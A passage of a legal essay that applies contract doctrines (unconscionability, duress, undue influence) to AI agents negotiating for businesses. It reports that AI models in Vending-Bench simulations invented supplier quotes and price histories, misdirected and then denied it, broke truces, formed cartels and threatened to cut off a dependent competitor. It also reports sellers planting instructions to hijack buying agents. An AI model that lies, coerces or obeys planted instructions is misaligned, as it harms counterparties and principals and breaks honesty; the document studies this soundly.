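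The judges gave two common examples of inequality. In the first, a person is so desperate that they would accept almost any terms, like the captain of a sinking ship. In the second, which the judges called cognitive asymmetry, only one party can really understand the terms. The second example is closer to the situation of the AI agents.

Justice Côté dissented. She thought the majority's threshold for inequality was so low that nearly all standard-form contracts would meet it, and she worried about the resulting uncertainty for businesses. She would have sent Heller to arbitration on condition that Uber advanced the filing fees. Justice Brown agreed with the majority that the clause was unenforceable, but on public policy grounds, and he also complained that the new test gave courts and businesses very little guidance. Their concern applies especially to AI agents. If a better agent counts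 as greater bargaining power, almost every automated deal will involve some inequality, and only the requirement that a deal be "improvident" will protect ordinary prices from legal challenge.

| | Weakness | What the stronger side must know | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Special disadvantage | Enough to make its conduct exploitative; the exact level is disputed | Stronger side must then show the deal was fair |
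| England | Serious disadvantage | Must knowingly take advantage | Overreaching and oppressive |
| Singapore | Physical, mental or emotional infirmity | Infirmity was evident, or ought to have been | Stronger side must then show the deal was fair |
| Canada | Unequal bargaining power | Nothing | Improvident |

### The weak agent as a poor broker

Suppose the bakery's owner had sent a human broker who was bad at his job. He revealed how much she could pay and agreed to $8,900, when a good broker would have bought the oven for $8,200. The contract binds her because she authorized him to make it. She may be able to sue him for carelessness, but she has no claim against the café for being better represented. The café had no way to check the broker's ability and no duty to do so. It may also have spent the money by the time she complains.

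In a dispute between two businesses, Australian courts would probably treat a weak AI agent as just a poor broker, in which case the bakery loses. Australian Contract Law's *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* describes a 2003 case about the Roberts family, shopkeepers who needed a new lease before they could sell their business. They had to sell largely because their daughter was ill, and the landlords knew it. The landlords agreed to a lease only if the family dropped its legal claims against them. The trial judge found a marked inequality of bargaining power and a disadvantage that came from the family's situation. The High Court held, by four to one, that there was no special disadvantage of any kind. Since the family's circumstances were not enough, a bakery's reliance on a cheap software subscription is unlikely to count as a special disadvantage.

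Stone explains that economists also want courts to respect an advantage that comes from gathering socially useful information, since people would otherwise have less reason to gather it. The café might make the same argument about paying for a better agent, but it works only if the agent's skill creates value, as when the agent discovers that the oven suits rye bread and finds a buyer who bakes it. Skill at detecting the bakery's limit only moves money between the two businesses. Stone notes that leaving such advantages alone can encourage wasteful spending on bargaining power. If the bakery responds by buying an equally good agent, the two businesses may end up splitting the surplus as they did before, minus the cost of both subscriptions.

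The comparison with a broker also overlooks that the parents' disadvantage in *Amadio* consisted partly of relying on a bad adviser. The bank could not defend itself by saying that they were responsible for choosing that adviser. Poor representation can therefore be part of a special disadvantage, provided the other side knows enough about it. The parents did sign the document themselves, whereas the bakery's agent concluded the deal on its own. But it would be odd if someone who never saw the terms had less protection than someone who saw and misunderstood them.

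A bakery with a bad human broker can at least try to recover its loss from him, but the supplier of a cheap AI agent may have excluded liability in its terms. A bakery that used the agent would then be worse off than one that used the broker, but that is a reason to make suppliers pay for defective agents, not the café.

### A weakness that the other side can measure

An AI agent's weaknesses are easier to study than a human negotiator's. Few people know a particular broker's bad habits, and he may negotiate better next week. But thousands of buyers may use copies of the same model, and a seller can practice against it. A large retailer could run thousands of practice negotiations with every popular shopping assistant, learn which ones concede and when, and adjust its own agent accordingly.

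The buyers would have trouble finding out, as the fairness ratings in Anthropic's office market suggest. Suppose a retailer's tests lead it to charge users of one assistant $6 more per purchase, and those users make 500,000 purchases a year. The retailer gains $3 million a year, but no single customer loses enough to investigate.

Such testing would supply much of the evidence that Kakavas lacked. A retailer that has measured a weakness and built its sales agent around it cannot claim inadvertence or indifference. This assumes that a court treats the software's findings as the retailer's own knowledge, but when the testing is deliberate, some employees would usually have read the results.

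The testing does not establish a special disadvantage. Overpaying by $6 does not show that a buyer was seriously unable to judge their own interests, even if half a million other purchases went the same way. Kakavas also lost a great deal through a small edge repeated over many bets, and the court treated the result as the ordinary business of a casino. Unlike Kakavas, who bore all of his losses himself, a buyer who loses $6 has little reason to sue.

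A statute may deal with repetition better than equity can. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits unconscionable conduct in business, and it can apply to a system of conduct even if nobody identifies a particular victim. Cheong and Zou discuss *Productivity Partners* (2024), in which the High Court applied section 21 to an online college whose students ran up debts to the government for their fees. The college had removed two enrollment checks that protected students from misconduct by its recruiters and from staying enrolled in unsuitable courses, though it knew that both problems were common. The judges condemned the system without relying on how the college had treated any one student. By analogy, a regulator could challenge a retailer's policy of exploiting a known flaw in a shopping assistant, even if no single $6 overcharge would reach a court.

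Cheong and Zou similarly propose extending the equitable test, so that courts ask whether a business ought to have known that its opaque system would leave a whole class of users unable to protect their interests. Their example is a travel insurer whose model can quote different prices for identical inputs and keeps no record of why. They think a court could treat the insurer as knowing about its customers' disadvantage if the insurer fails to monitor the system or explain its decisions to customers.

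This proposal has two difficulties as a remedy for a capability gap. It is designed for customers who face a company's software alone, whereas a customer with their own AI agent has some help, even if it isn't very good. It would also require Australian judges to accept something close to the constructive notice they rejected in *Kakavas*. Still, the present rule has the unattractive effect of benefiting a retailer that never tests its agent against weaker ones, because the retailer then knows less that a claimant could prove it knew. *Stubbings* limits this benefit, but only where the danger to the other party is obvious without testing.

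### An agent that cannot recognize a loss

Whether a weaker agent creates a special disadvantage depends largely on what it is unable to do. An agent that pays $8,900 where a better one would have paid $8,500 has done a mediocre job of a task it could handle, since it compared the price with its limit and stayed within it. No court would describe that as a serious inability to judge the bakery's interests, even if the gap were a few hundred dollars wider.

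Some of Liang and Xu's baseline models, however, cannot tell whether a deal loses money. Stone explains that even economic theories that tolerate very unequal splits treat unequal bargaining power as a problem when a party cannot work out whether it would be better off with no deal. Wasserman Mitchell (2026), in *The Relational Foundations of Contractual Obligation*, finds a similar limit in American case law. He argues that courts enforce hard bargains between very unequal parties as long as each has a meaningful capacity to refuse and to help shape the terms. An agent that cannot recognize a loss may be free to refuse a deal, but it cannot reliably tell when it should.

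Incapacity alone would still not win the case outside Canada, because the café must also know about it, and one side usually can't see the other's loss. If the bakery's agent agrees to $9,400, the café and its agent see only a buyer willing to pay that much, not the bakery's $9,000 limit. Many buyers have good reasons to pay more than the usual price, such as an oven that broke the day before a wedding.

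Sometimes the weaker agent reveals its weakness, as some buyers' agents did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment when they disclosed their budgets. Suppose the bakery's agent writes that the oven is worth at most $9,000 to its owner, then accepts a price of $14,000 four messages later. Similar ovens sell for $8,000. The café's log then contains clear evidence that the buyer's software cannot protect the buyer. This resembles what Virgo knew about the Amadios, who were agreeing to something no informed person in their position would have signed.

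The bakery would have a respectable claim in Australia on those facts. The weakness is serious and evident, accepting the money may count as taking advantage of it, and the café would have to prove that $14,000 was fair. In Canada the bakery could argue that there was a cognitive asymmetry and that the price was improvident, without having to prove what anyone at the café knew. An English court would also require morally culpable conduct. It might find this if a person at the café saw the exchange and let the sale go through, but probably not if everyone was asleep. In Singapore the claim would fail unless judges extended "infirmity" to software. In all four countries the bakery might do better with the simpler argument that the café had reason to know the agent was exceeding its authority.

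The café could easily avoid the problem by having its agent stop and ask for a person at the bakery to confirm the price. The bank in *Amadio* had to do something comparable for the parents, which would have meant an awkward conversation for Virgo. An AI agent would only have to send one message and perhaps wait a few hours. Under the approach that Bigwood and colleagues favor, carelessly failing to send that message could be enough for relief once the weakness was plain. Requiring the message in every negotiation with a slightly weaker agent would be unreasonable, since sellers would have to interrupt most of their sales and the buyers' agents would save nobody any time.

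The bakery's agent, which gives way whenever a message mentions a deadline, falls between these cases. It can do the arithmetic, and it stayed within its limit at $8,900. But Kakavas lost partly because no court had found that he suffered from a continuous compulsion. A gambler's compulsion is hard to prove because nobody can put him through the same situation again under identical conditions. The bakery can rerun its agent a thousand times, with and without the forty reminders. If the agent gives way in nearly every run with the reminders and holds out in most runs without them, that is better evidence of a disabling weakness than a psychologist could give about a person. And if the café had discovered the flaw and planned its messages around it, a court could reasonably call the café's state of mind predatory.

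The café could still defend the $8,900 price by pointing out that it was within the bakery's limit and only about 11 percent above the market, and that the bakery got its oven a month sooner than it could have elsewhere. An Australian court might well accept the price as fair, just and reasonable, however the café's agent obtained it.

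## Duress and the line between a threat and hard bargaining

The oven sale so far has not involved a threat. Suppose the two agents settle on $8,900 on Monday, with delivery on Friday, and the bakery is opening a second shop on Saturday. On Thursday night the café's agent writes that the café won't hand over the oven unless the bakery pays $10,400. The bakery's agent agrees.

The bakery's agent may have done its job well. If a canceled opening would cost $20,000, paying another $1,500 is the rational choice, and an agent as capable as the other side's would probably have paid too. The bakery's complaint is about the threat, so it doesn't depend on a capability gap between the agents.

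### What the victim must prove

Under section 175 of the *Restatement*, the victim has to prove an improper threat, causation and the lack of a reasonable alternative.

Section 176 divides improper threats into two groups. Threats in the first group are improper whatever terms result. They include threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as damaging property), to have someone prosecuted, or to bring a lawsuit in bad faith, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under a contract with the victim. The café's message on Thursday night is probably a threat of this last kind. It might not be if the café had discovered that it must pay $1,500 to have a wall removed before the oven can leave, because asking a buyer to share an unexpected cost can be honest renegotiation.

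The second group covers threats to do something that may be lawful. These are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair and at least one of these conditions holds: the threatened act would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person who makes the threat, earlier unfair dealing made the threat much more effective, or the threat otherwise uses power for illegitimate ends. The last condition gives judges a lot of discretion.

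Under the *Restatement*'s comments, causation depends on whether the threat substantially contributed to the particular victim's decision. Early courts asked whether the threat would have overcome a brave man, and later courts asked whether it would have overcome a person of ordinary firmness. In business cases, English courts usually ask whether the victim would have agreed without the threat, a harder test for the victim to meet than substantial contribution.

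Whether the bakery had a reasonable alternative is a practical question. If it could rent an oven for a month for $300 and sue the café for the cost, it had one and should have used it. If nobody nearby rents ovens, the right to sue for damages in two years' time doesn't help the bakery open on Saturday.

A threat, unlike an ordinary offer, would leave the person who refuses it with less than they were entitled to. On Monday, the café could say "pay $8,900 or I'll sell to someone else", and a bakery that refused would be no worse off than before. By Thursday the bakery was entitled to an oven for $8,900, so refusing the new price would leave it with less than it was owed. Most disputes about duress are about what the victim was entitled to before the threat.

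### Gears for the Navy

The leading American case on threats to break a contract is *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971). Loral had a $6 million contract to supply the U.S. Navy with radar sets, with fixed penalties for late delivery. Austin was making 23 of the roughly 40 gear parts. In 1966 Loral won a second Navy contract and told Austin that it would order only the parts on which Austin had bid lowest.

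Austin replied that it would stop deliveries under the first contract unless Loral ordered all 40 parts from it. It also demanded higher prices on the first contract, even for parts it had already delivered, and then stopped deliveries. Loral contacted ten makers of precision gears, found that none could deliver in time, and gave in, writing that it had "no choice or alternative". After the last delivery, Loral tried to recover $22,250 in price increases.

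New York's highest court ruled for Loral by four votes to three. The majority held that a threat to break a contract is not duress by itself. The victim must also show that it could not get the goods elsewhere and that an ordinary lawsuit for breach would not be an adequate remedy. Austin argued that Loral should have looked further for another supplier, but the majority thought it enough that Loral had contacted the manufacturers it believed capable of the work. The dissenters considered this a question of fact, which the lower courts had already decided against Loral.

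An AI agent could do a search like Loral's much faster. If the bakery's agent can ask 200 dealers for an oven within a minute, a judge may expect it to have done so before paying the extra $1,500. A faster search would have helped Loral less, because its problem was how long the gears took to make.

### Why the travel agent lost

Duress is harder to prove when the threatened act is lawful. Times Travel was a small family business in Birmingham that depended almost entirely on selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline with direct flights between the United Kingdom and Pakistan. Many of the airline's agents believed it owed them unpaid commission, and some sued. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end its agents' contracts, as it was entitled to do, and cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60. It offered a new contract on condition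 that the agency gave up its claims to past commission. Times Travel signed but later sued.

In *Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel*, the trial judge found duress, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the airline. Times Travel was under severe pressure and would have lost its business if it had refused. But the airline threatened only what it was free to do and genuinely believed it did not owe the commission, so the pressure was not "illegitimate", English law's term for improper.

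All five judges accepted that a threat to do something lawful can sometimes be duress, but they disagreed about when. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, tied the doctrine to two kinds of conduct that courts of equity had already condemned as unconscionable. One is using knowledge of a crime to extract a promise from the suspect or the suspect's family. The other appears in *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), in which a company's former chairman used forgery and false evidence to block a rescue plan until the liquidators agreed to drop their claims against him. Hodge expected findings of lawful-act duress to be very rare in commercial bargaining. English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith, and he thought monopolies were a matter for Parliament.

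Lord Burrows would have asked, more specifically, whether the airline had deliberately created or increased the agency's vulnerability to its demand, and whether it had made that demand in bad faith, without genuinely believing that it had a defense to the claims for commission. Since the airline did believe it had a defense, the agency lost on his test as well.

The two tests could give different results in another case. Suppose a flour mill owes the bakery a $3,000 refund and knows it. The mill persuades the bakery to close its accounts with other suppliers, then refuses to sell it any more flour unless it gives up the refund. Burrows would probably call this duress. Under Hodge's approach, the bakery would also need to show that the mill used reprehensible means, and friendly sales talk may not qualify. Section 176 seems closer to Burrows's test, because it lets a court consider whether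 prior unfair dealing made the threat more effective.

A café that has not yet sold the oven is in an even stronger position than the airline. It owes the bakery nothing, so it can refuse any price below $8,999 and say so bluntly.

### A whaling ship on the rocks

*Post v. Jones* (1856) arose from the wreck of the whaling ship *Richmond*, which ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait in August 1849 with a nearly full cargo of oil and whalebone. Three other whalers arrived, but they had limited space left and winter was coming. Their captains bought oil at an auction on the spot for about a dollar a barrel. These buyers had not caused the emergency or broken a contract.

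The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat this as a real sale. There had been "no market, no money, no competition", and the *Richmond*'s captain had to take what the others offered or get nothing. The Court instead treated the buyers as rescuers, gave them a reward for saving the cargo, and awarded the rest of the cargo's value to the *Richmond*'s owners.

This result would be hard to reach under section 175, because the three captains threatened, at most, not to buy. The Court applied admiralty law, which had long regulated bargains between rescuers and people in distress at sea. English judges did the same in *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), where a tugboat's master refused to throw a rope for less than £1,000. The court cut the payment to £200.

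On land, courts have usually enforced hard bargains struck with people in urgent need, as a Texas court did in Batsakis v. Demotsis, which concerned a loan of drachmae in occupied Greece. Admiralty courts have been more willing to intervene, partly because they already had a practice of setting rewards for rescue. They could cancel an extortionate price and still leave sailors with good reason to help. A judge who canceled a high price for emergency plumbing would have no comparable scale of rewards to apply.

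The difference between *Austin* and *Post* matters for AI agents because a capable agent might be very good at finding emergencies. If the café's agent reads the bakery's announcement of its opening and raises its price before any sale, it has found an emergency, and outside admiralty law this is generally hard bargaining. If it instead agrees to the sale, waits until Thursday and then refuses to deliver, it has created the emergency.

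### What AI agents did with vending machines

AI agents have both made threats and bargained hard in some simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of how well AI models run a business, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. An arena version puts several models' machines at the same location and lets the models email one another and trade inventory.

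*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Claude World, 2026) reports that the model was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance, which encourages ruthlessness. The models also sometimes recognized that they were in a simulation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would act this way in real markets, but they are useful examples to sort into legal categories.

#### Selling to a rival that had run out

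In one arena game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a competitor run by GPT-5.2 had run out of stock and badly needed more. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 sold the competitor goods at markups of 22 to 75 percent. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models", and one of its examples is taking advantage of a player in trouble.

This was hard bargaining. Opus 4.6 owed its rival no stock and threatened only to keep its own goods. Unlike the *Richmond*'s captain, the rival risked only some days of lost sales and could order from a supplier and wait. It may also have made money on the deal. If Opus 4.6 bought a candy bar for $1.00 and sold it to the rival for $1.75, the rival could charge customers $2.50 and still earn 75 cents.

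Other conduct by Opus 4.6 makes the answer less certain. Futurism reports that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied it. If it described those suppliers as cheap, that was misrepresentation. If the bad advice had also caused the shortage, the model would have been profiting from an emergency it had helped to create. A court might then see prior unfair dealing, but it would still need to find a threat.

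#### Making a competitor dependent

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate the competitor's prices. In its reasoning, the model described "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

The plan is not duress, because a threat must be communicated before it can induce a contract. Selling stock to a rival is lawful, and so is hoping that the rival will come to rely on it. But if a court later found that the supplier had threatened to cut off supplies, the plan would be useful evidence that the supplier had created the dependence deliberately.

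According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests for Anthropic, an early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, went further by making a competitor dependent on its wholesale supplies and then threatening to cut them off unless it could dictate prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists this tactic among the bad practices of earlier Claude models and reports that Opus 4.8 did not repeat it.

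Whether this was duress depends on the supply arrangement. If Mythos Preview had promised a year of deliveries, its threat to stop resembled Austin's. If it sold stock one order at a time, it was free to stop, as the airline was. Deliberately making the competitor dependent would satisfy the first half of Burrows's test, but the second half would be awkward to apply because a demand to control someone's prices is not a claim to money owed. Hodge's majority would probably require a worse means of creating that dependence than offering convenient supplies. In either case, the claim would fail if the competitor could go back to its old suppliers, because it would have had a reasonable alternative.

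Of the acts described here, this one comes closest to duress. It may also break competition law, which restricts price agreements between competitors and doesn't require proof of a threat. The price cartels that several models formed may break it too. Andon Labs found that in some of its other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

#### Inventing competing quotes

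TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made up quotes from competing suppliers to get better prices. The false quotes were misrepresentation. Telling a supplier that a competitor charges less also implies a threat to buy elsewhere, but a buyer is entitled to do that.

Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rival agents, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Breaking a promise is misrepresentation only if the party never meant to keep it. In either case, a rival could hardly sue if the truce was an agreement to keep prices up, because courts generally refuse to enforce such agreements.

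Instructions can restrain agents as well as provoke them. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI models treat other AI models they manage. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in the models tested.

### Where bluffing ends

Negotiators often mislead each other, and the law tolerates some of it. If the bakery's agent writes that it cannot go above $8,000 when its limit is $9,000, the statement is false, but the café has no remedy. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers are similar. Under a comment on the rule against false statements, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. Experienced negotiators expect such claims and discount them.

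A false claim about somebody else's offer is different because it describes an event that either happened or didn't. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a tenant alleged that the landlord had falsely claimed that another person had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. Courts had previously dismissed such statements as sales talk, but the highest court in Massachusetts held that the tenant could sue for deceit.

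Andon Labs drew the same line in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), its test of three newer models. Asking a supplier for a low price is normal negotiation, it says, but using an invented price history as leverage is lying. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that figure, 26 percent below what Opus was actually paying.

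In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's charges. For example, it claimed the distributor had charged 95 cents for a can of Coke that had cost about $1.20. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

Grok 4.7 came closer to the line. Grok asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could "match $2.45". The word "match" suggests another offer, but a court might treat the message as a bid. Two steps later, Grok told a different supplier that its other wholesaler charged $2.45. That was a false statement of fact, though the real price was only ten cents higher.

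Under the *Restatement*, a misrepresentation makes a contract voidable if it was either fraudulent or material, it induced the other party to agree, and that party was justified in relying on it. A deliberate lie about ten cents can therefore qualify if the supplier relied on it. The new supplier matched the invented $1.00 quote, which is fairly good evidence that it did.

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, the text the model can draw on, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This sensibly separates lying from forgetting, since models often misremember prices. But a supplier can sometimes get out of a contract because of an innocent mistake about a material fact, so Andon Labs' count would miss some statements that matter in court.

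Profitable bargaining does not seem to require lies. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it finished the solo version of the simulation with an average of $15,515, the highest balance of the five models compared. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of lying on each score. Still, the result makes it harder for a principal to argue that an honest agent could not compete.

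### Whether anyone can coerce a program

Traditional descriptions of duress seem to require a frightened human being. The court in *Austin* described a wrongful threat "precluding the exercise of his free will". In *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), an appeal from Hong Kong to the Privy Council in London, Lord Scarman required a coercion of the will that vitiates consent, meaning that it deprives the consent of legal effect. If duress requires an overborne will, the café could argue that no will was overborne, because an AI agent does not worry about Saturday's opening.

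That description never fitted the cases well. The scholar Patrick Atiyah pointed out in 1982 that victims of duress usually know what they are doing. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has made a sensible choice, and the worse the threat, the more clearly they intend to comply. Scarman himself moved toward this view that year in *The Universe Sentinel*, describing a victim who submits intentionally after realizing there is no other practical choice.

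Loral was a company, so it had no feelings to overbear either. Its managers may have been anxious, but the majority concentrated on the ten manufacturers, the Navy's delivery dates and the inadequacy of a lawsuit. Those facts would have been the same if software had written Loral's letter. A rule that required fear would also let people safely threaten any firm that had handed its purchasing to an AI agent.

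The requirement of no reasonable alternative therefore applies to software almost unchanged. A judge can ask whether another oven was available by Saturday without asking what the bakery's agent felt. Speed complicates the question, because if the café's agent demands an answer within ten seconds while the bakery's owner is asleep, she loses alternatives she would have found in the morning. A court might reasonably count the short deadline as part of the threat, though it might also ask why she gave her agent no way to wake her.

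Causation needs more adjustment, because the *Restatement* test depends on what made this particular victim agree. Experts can rerun the bakery's agent on Thursday night's exchange many times, with the threat and with a polite request for the same money. Suppose the agent pays in 70 of 100 runs with the threat and in 40 of 100 with the request. If the threat never makes the agent less willing to pay, then about 40 of the 70 would have paid anyway. The chance that the threat caused the payment in the real deal is therefore 30 out of 70, or 43 percent.

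If the agent pays with probability *p* when threatened and *q* when merely asked, the chance that the threat caused a given payment is 1 − *q*/*p*. This exceeds one half only if the threat more than doubles the rate at which the agent pays. The bakery's agent pays 40 percent of the time when asked and 70 percent when threatened, so the bakery would fail the English test, because its agent would more likely than not have paid anyway. The bakery could still succeed in America, where an increase of that size might well count as a substantial contribution. Oddly, an agent that gives in to polite requests weakens its principal's claim.

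Sometimes the threat is made against the agent and not the principal. According to *Andon Labs*, some Vending-Bench games began with instructions saying that only the most profitable agents would continue after a year and that the others would be shut down. A principal who writes such instructions is putting pressure on its own agent, so the principal can't use that pressure as a complaint against the other side.

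The café's agent might write to the bakery's agent, "Accept $10,400 or I'll have you shut down." If a person threatened to hurt a bakery employee unless he signed, the bakery could escape the contract. An AI agent may also change its behavior in response to a threat, and rerunning the negotiation could prove it. But if the café has no power to shut anything down, the threat takes nothing from the bakery. Before any sale, the bakery can decline, so it has a reasonable alternative even if its agent writes as though it has none. If the café could disable the agent or delete the bakery's records, it would be threatening a crime or a tort against the bakery, and ordinary duress would apply.

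Software can also refuse every threat without exception, which people find difficult. If the café knows that the bakery's agent never pays more after a threat, it has little to gain by threatening. The policy would be expensive if the café tried anyway and the opening failed. A court should not hold the bakery's use of a more flexible agent against it, because the relevant alternatives are those available when the threat arrived, and by then it was too late to buy different software.

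Duress does not cover the forty reminders that the café's agent sent the bakery about a genuine deadline. However well they worked, the reminders were persuasion rather than a threat, because the agent sent them before any contract existed and the bakery could have refused without losing anything it was entitled to.

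## Undue influence, trust and divided loyalty

The café's forty reminders were persuasion, so the doctrine to consider is undue influence. Section 177 of the *Restatement* covers unfair persuasion when the persuader dominates the victim, or when their relationship justifies the victim in assuming that the persuader won't act against the victim's welfare, as a client assumes of a lawyer. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, explains that the wrong is the misuse of trust or power, so a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. Courts consider, among other things, how unfair the bargain was and whether the victim could get independent advice.

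### The teacher who resigned without sleep

*Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) shows how persuasion can be unfair without a relationship of trust. In June 1964, police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They said that they wanted to help him, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that he should resign at once. They told him that if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest. He signed. The criminal charges were dismissed in July, but the district would not take him back.

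The California Court of Appeal rejected his claim of duress, because starting dismissal proceedings was the officials' legal duty. It also found no relationship of trust, since an employer and an employee negotiating the end of a job each look after their own interests. But it let him go to trial on undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Such persuasion involves a susceptible victim and excessive pressure. Ordinary pressure on a weak person and extraordinary pressure on a normal one can both qualify.

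The court also held that ordinary sales persuasion is not undue influence. A woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it because the saleswoman did all she could to persuade her, and a man who buys desert land after a glowing sales pitch must keep it. To separate these cases from Odorizzi's, the court listed seven signs of excessive persuasion and said that persuasion may be excessive when a number of them occur together.

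| Sign | What Odorizzi alleged | Between two AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual time | The day after his arrest | Little, since software does not tire |
| Unusual place | His apartment | Almost nothing |
| Demand to finish at once | Resign immediately | Something, if it prevents comparison or approval |
| Stress on the dangers of delay | Dismissal and publicity | Something, if the agent gives way to repetition |
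| Several persuaders against one | Superintendent and principal | Little, unless copies pose as separate parties |
| No outside advisers | Nobody was with him | Depends on why the principal was absent |
| Claims that there is no time for advice | No time for a lawyer | A good deal |

The first two signs matter between people because a grieving widow at home or a patient in a hospital bed is less able to resist, but an AI agent negotiates as well at 3 a.m. as at noon. The hour could still matter if the café's agent had waited until the bakery's owner was asleep because she reviewed large purchases by day. The *Odorizzi* court cited a Michigan case in which a broker arrived with four other people at 1 a.m. and told a landowner that he couldn't wait until morning. Part of the landowner's difficulty was that she could not get advice at that hour, and a sleeping owner can't get advice either.

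The number of agents on one side is even weaker evidence of undue influence, because a café can run fifty copies of its agent for almost nothing and the bakery's agent has no reason to yield to greater numbers. If the copies posed as rival buyers, the problem would be misrepresentation.

Time pressure still matters, mainly because of its effect on the owner. Her agent can easily compare dealers within a five-minute deadline, but she may not have time to approve the price. The clearest warning sign would be a message urging the agent to accept before consulting her, much as the officials told Odorizzi he had no time to consult a lawyer.

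The court's phrase about will and judgment also fits the forty reminders rather well. The first reminder gave the bakery's agent information, and perhaps the second showed that the café was serious, but the other 38 added nothing. If the agent would have paid $8,500 after two reminders but paid $8,900 after forty, the extra $400 came from repetition, not from any reason to think the oven was worth more.

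The bakery would still have difficulty with the other half of the test. The victims in the cases the court cited were elderly, sick, bereaved or exhausted, and California's statute covers taking unfair advantage of a person's "weakness of mind" or distress. A judge would have to treat a defect in purchased software as a weakness of the bakery's mind, and would probably be reluctant to do so when the price was $8,900 for an oven the bakery valued at $9,000.

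### How easily sellers sway buying agents

Researchers have measured how susceptible buying agents are to manipulation by sellers, though mostly in simulations. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors through businesses' agents. Some businesses made false claims or planted instructions for the buying agents. With GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulating businesses typically received fewer than one of three possible payments, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, businesses that planted instructions often received every payment.

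That last result comes closer to domination than anything in the oven sale. The *Odorizzi* court said that under undue influence, the victim's apparent will is really the persuader's. An agent that obeys the seller's planted instructions fits that description almost literally. But a principal would probably prefer to claim fraud, because then it would not have to persuade a court that software has a will.

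Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested also favored the first proposal it received. The bias was mildest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where the first proposal won 60 percent of the time and the third won 13.3 percent. In other cases, the first proposal won up to 100 percent of the time, and the third usually won almost none of the time. The order of search results affected the leading models much less. They seem to compare businesses on a list reasonably well, but to stop comparing once an acceptable offer arrives.

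An AI agent's tendency to accept early offers could cost its principal a lot when a better offer comes later. But a seller who merely answers quickly has not influenced anyone unfairly, and neither has a shop that pays for a good location.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested more ordinary sales talk in a later study, *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed models two equivalent products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that happened at a 10 percent premium, the sentence was worth 10 percent. Across 113,472 trials, warnings that stock was running out were worth at most 2 percent in the six models that engaged with the task. When the prices were equal, Claude Sonnet chose the product with the warning only 19 percent of the time.

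Claims of popularity and expert approval affected some models much more than others. A strong claim about sales was worth 12.9 percent of the price to GPT-4o, or about $17 on a $130 product, and an expert recommendation was worth 19.8 percent. The same claims were worth 1.8 and 1.6 percent to Claude Sonnet. These figures also depend on how sensitive each model is to price, so they do not measure gullibility alone.

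The *Odorizzi* signs thus fit these agents badly. Three of the seven concern urgency, which barely moved the agents, whereas a line about satisfied customers sometimes moved them a lot. Buecheler and colleagues tested only one warning about stock, in a single message, so an agent might still give way after forty reminders. Yet a court that looked only for haste would miss claims about popularity or expert approval, which work far better on GPT-4o. It would also have no obvious reason to condemn those claims, because they are ordinary advertising when true.

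A more capable agent is not always safer. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) summarizes a study of deceptive website designs, DECEPTICON, which found that larger models were more susceptible. In another study, CAVEAT, the share of agents buying the best product fell sharply when a marketplace used sponsored placement, charges added late in the purchase and preselected bundles, even though these cues were truthful.

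### When trust shifts the burden of proof

The second route is easier for a victim to prove, because a court can infer the unfair persuasion. The leading authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had given a bank a charge over her share of the family home to secure the debts of her husband or his company, and later said he had pressured or misled her.

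Lord Nicholls explained that a claimant normally has to prove undue influence like any other wrong, but a court will presume it if she proves two facts. The first is that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he gained ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it. The other party must then produce evidence that he did not abuse his influence, and he needs a better explanation the more the deal disadvantaged her.

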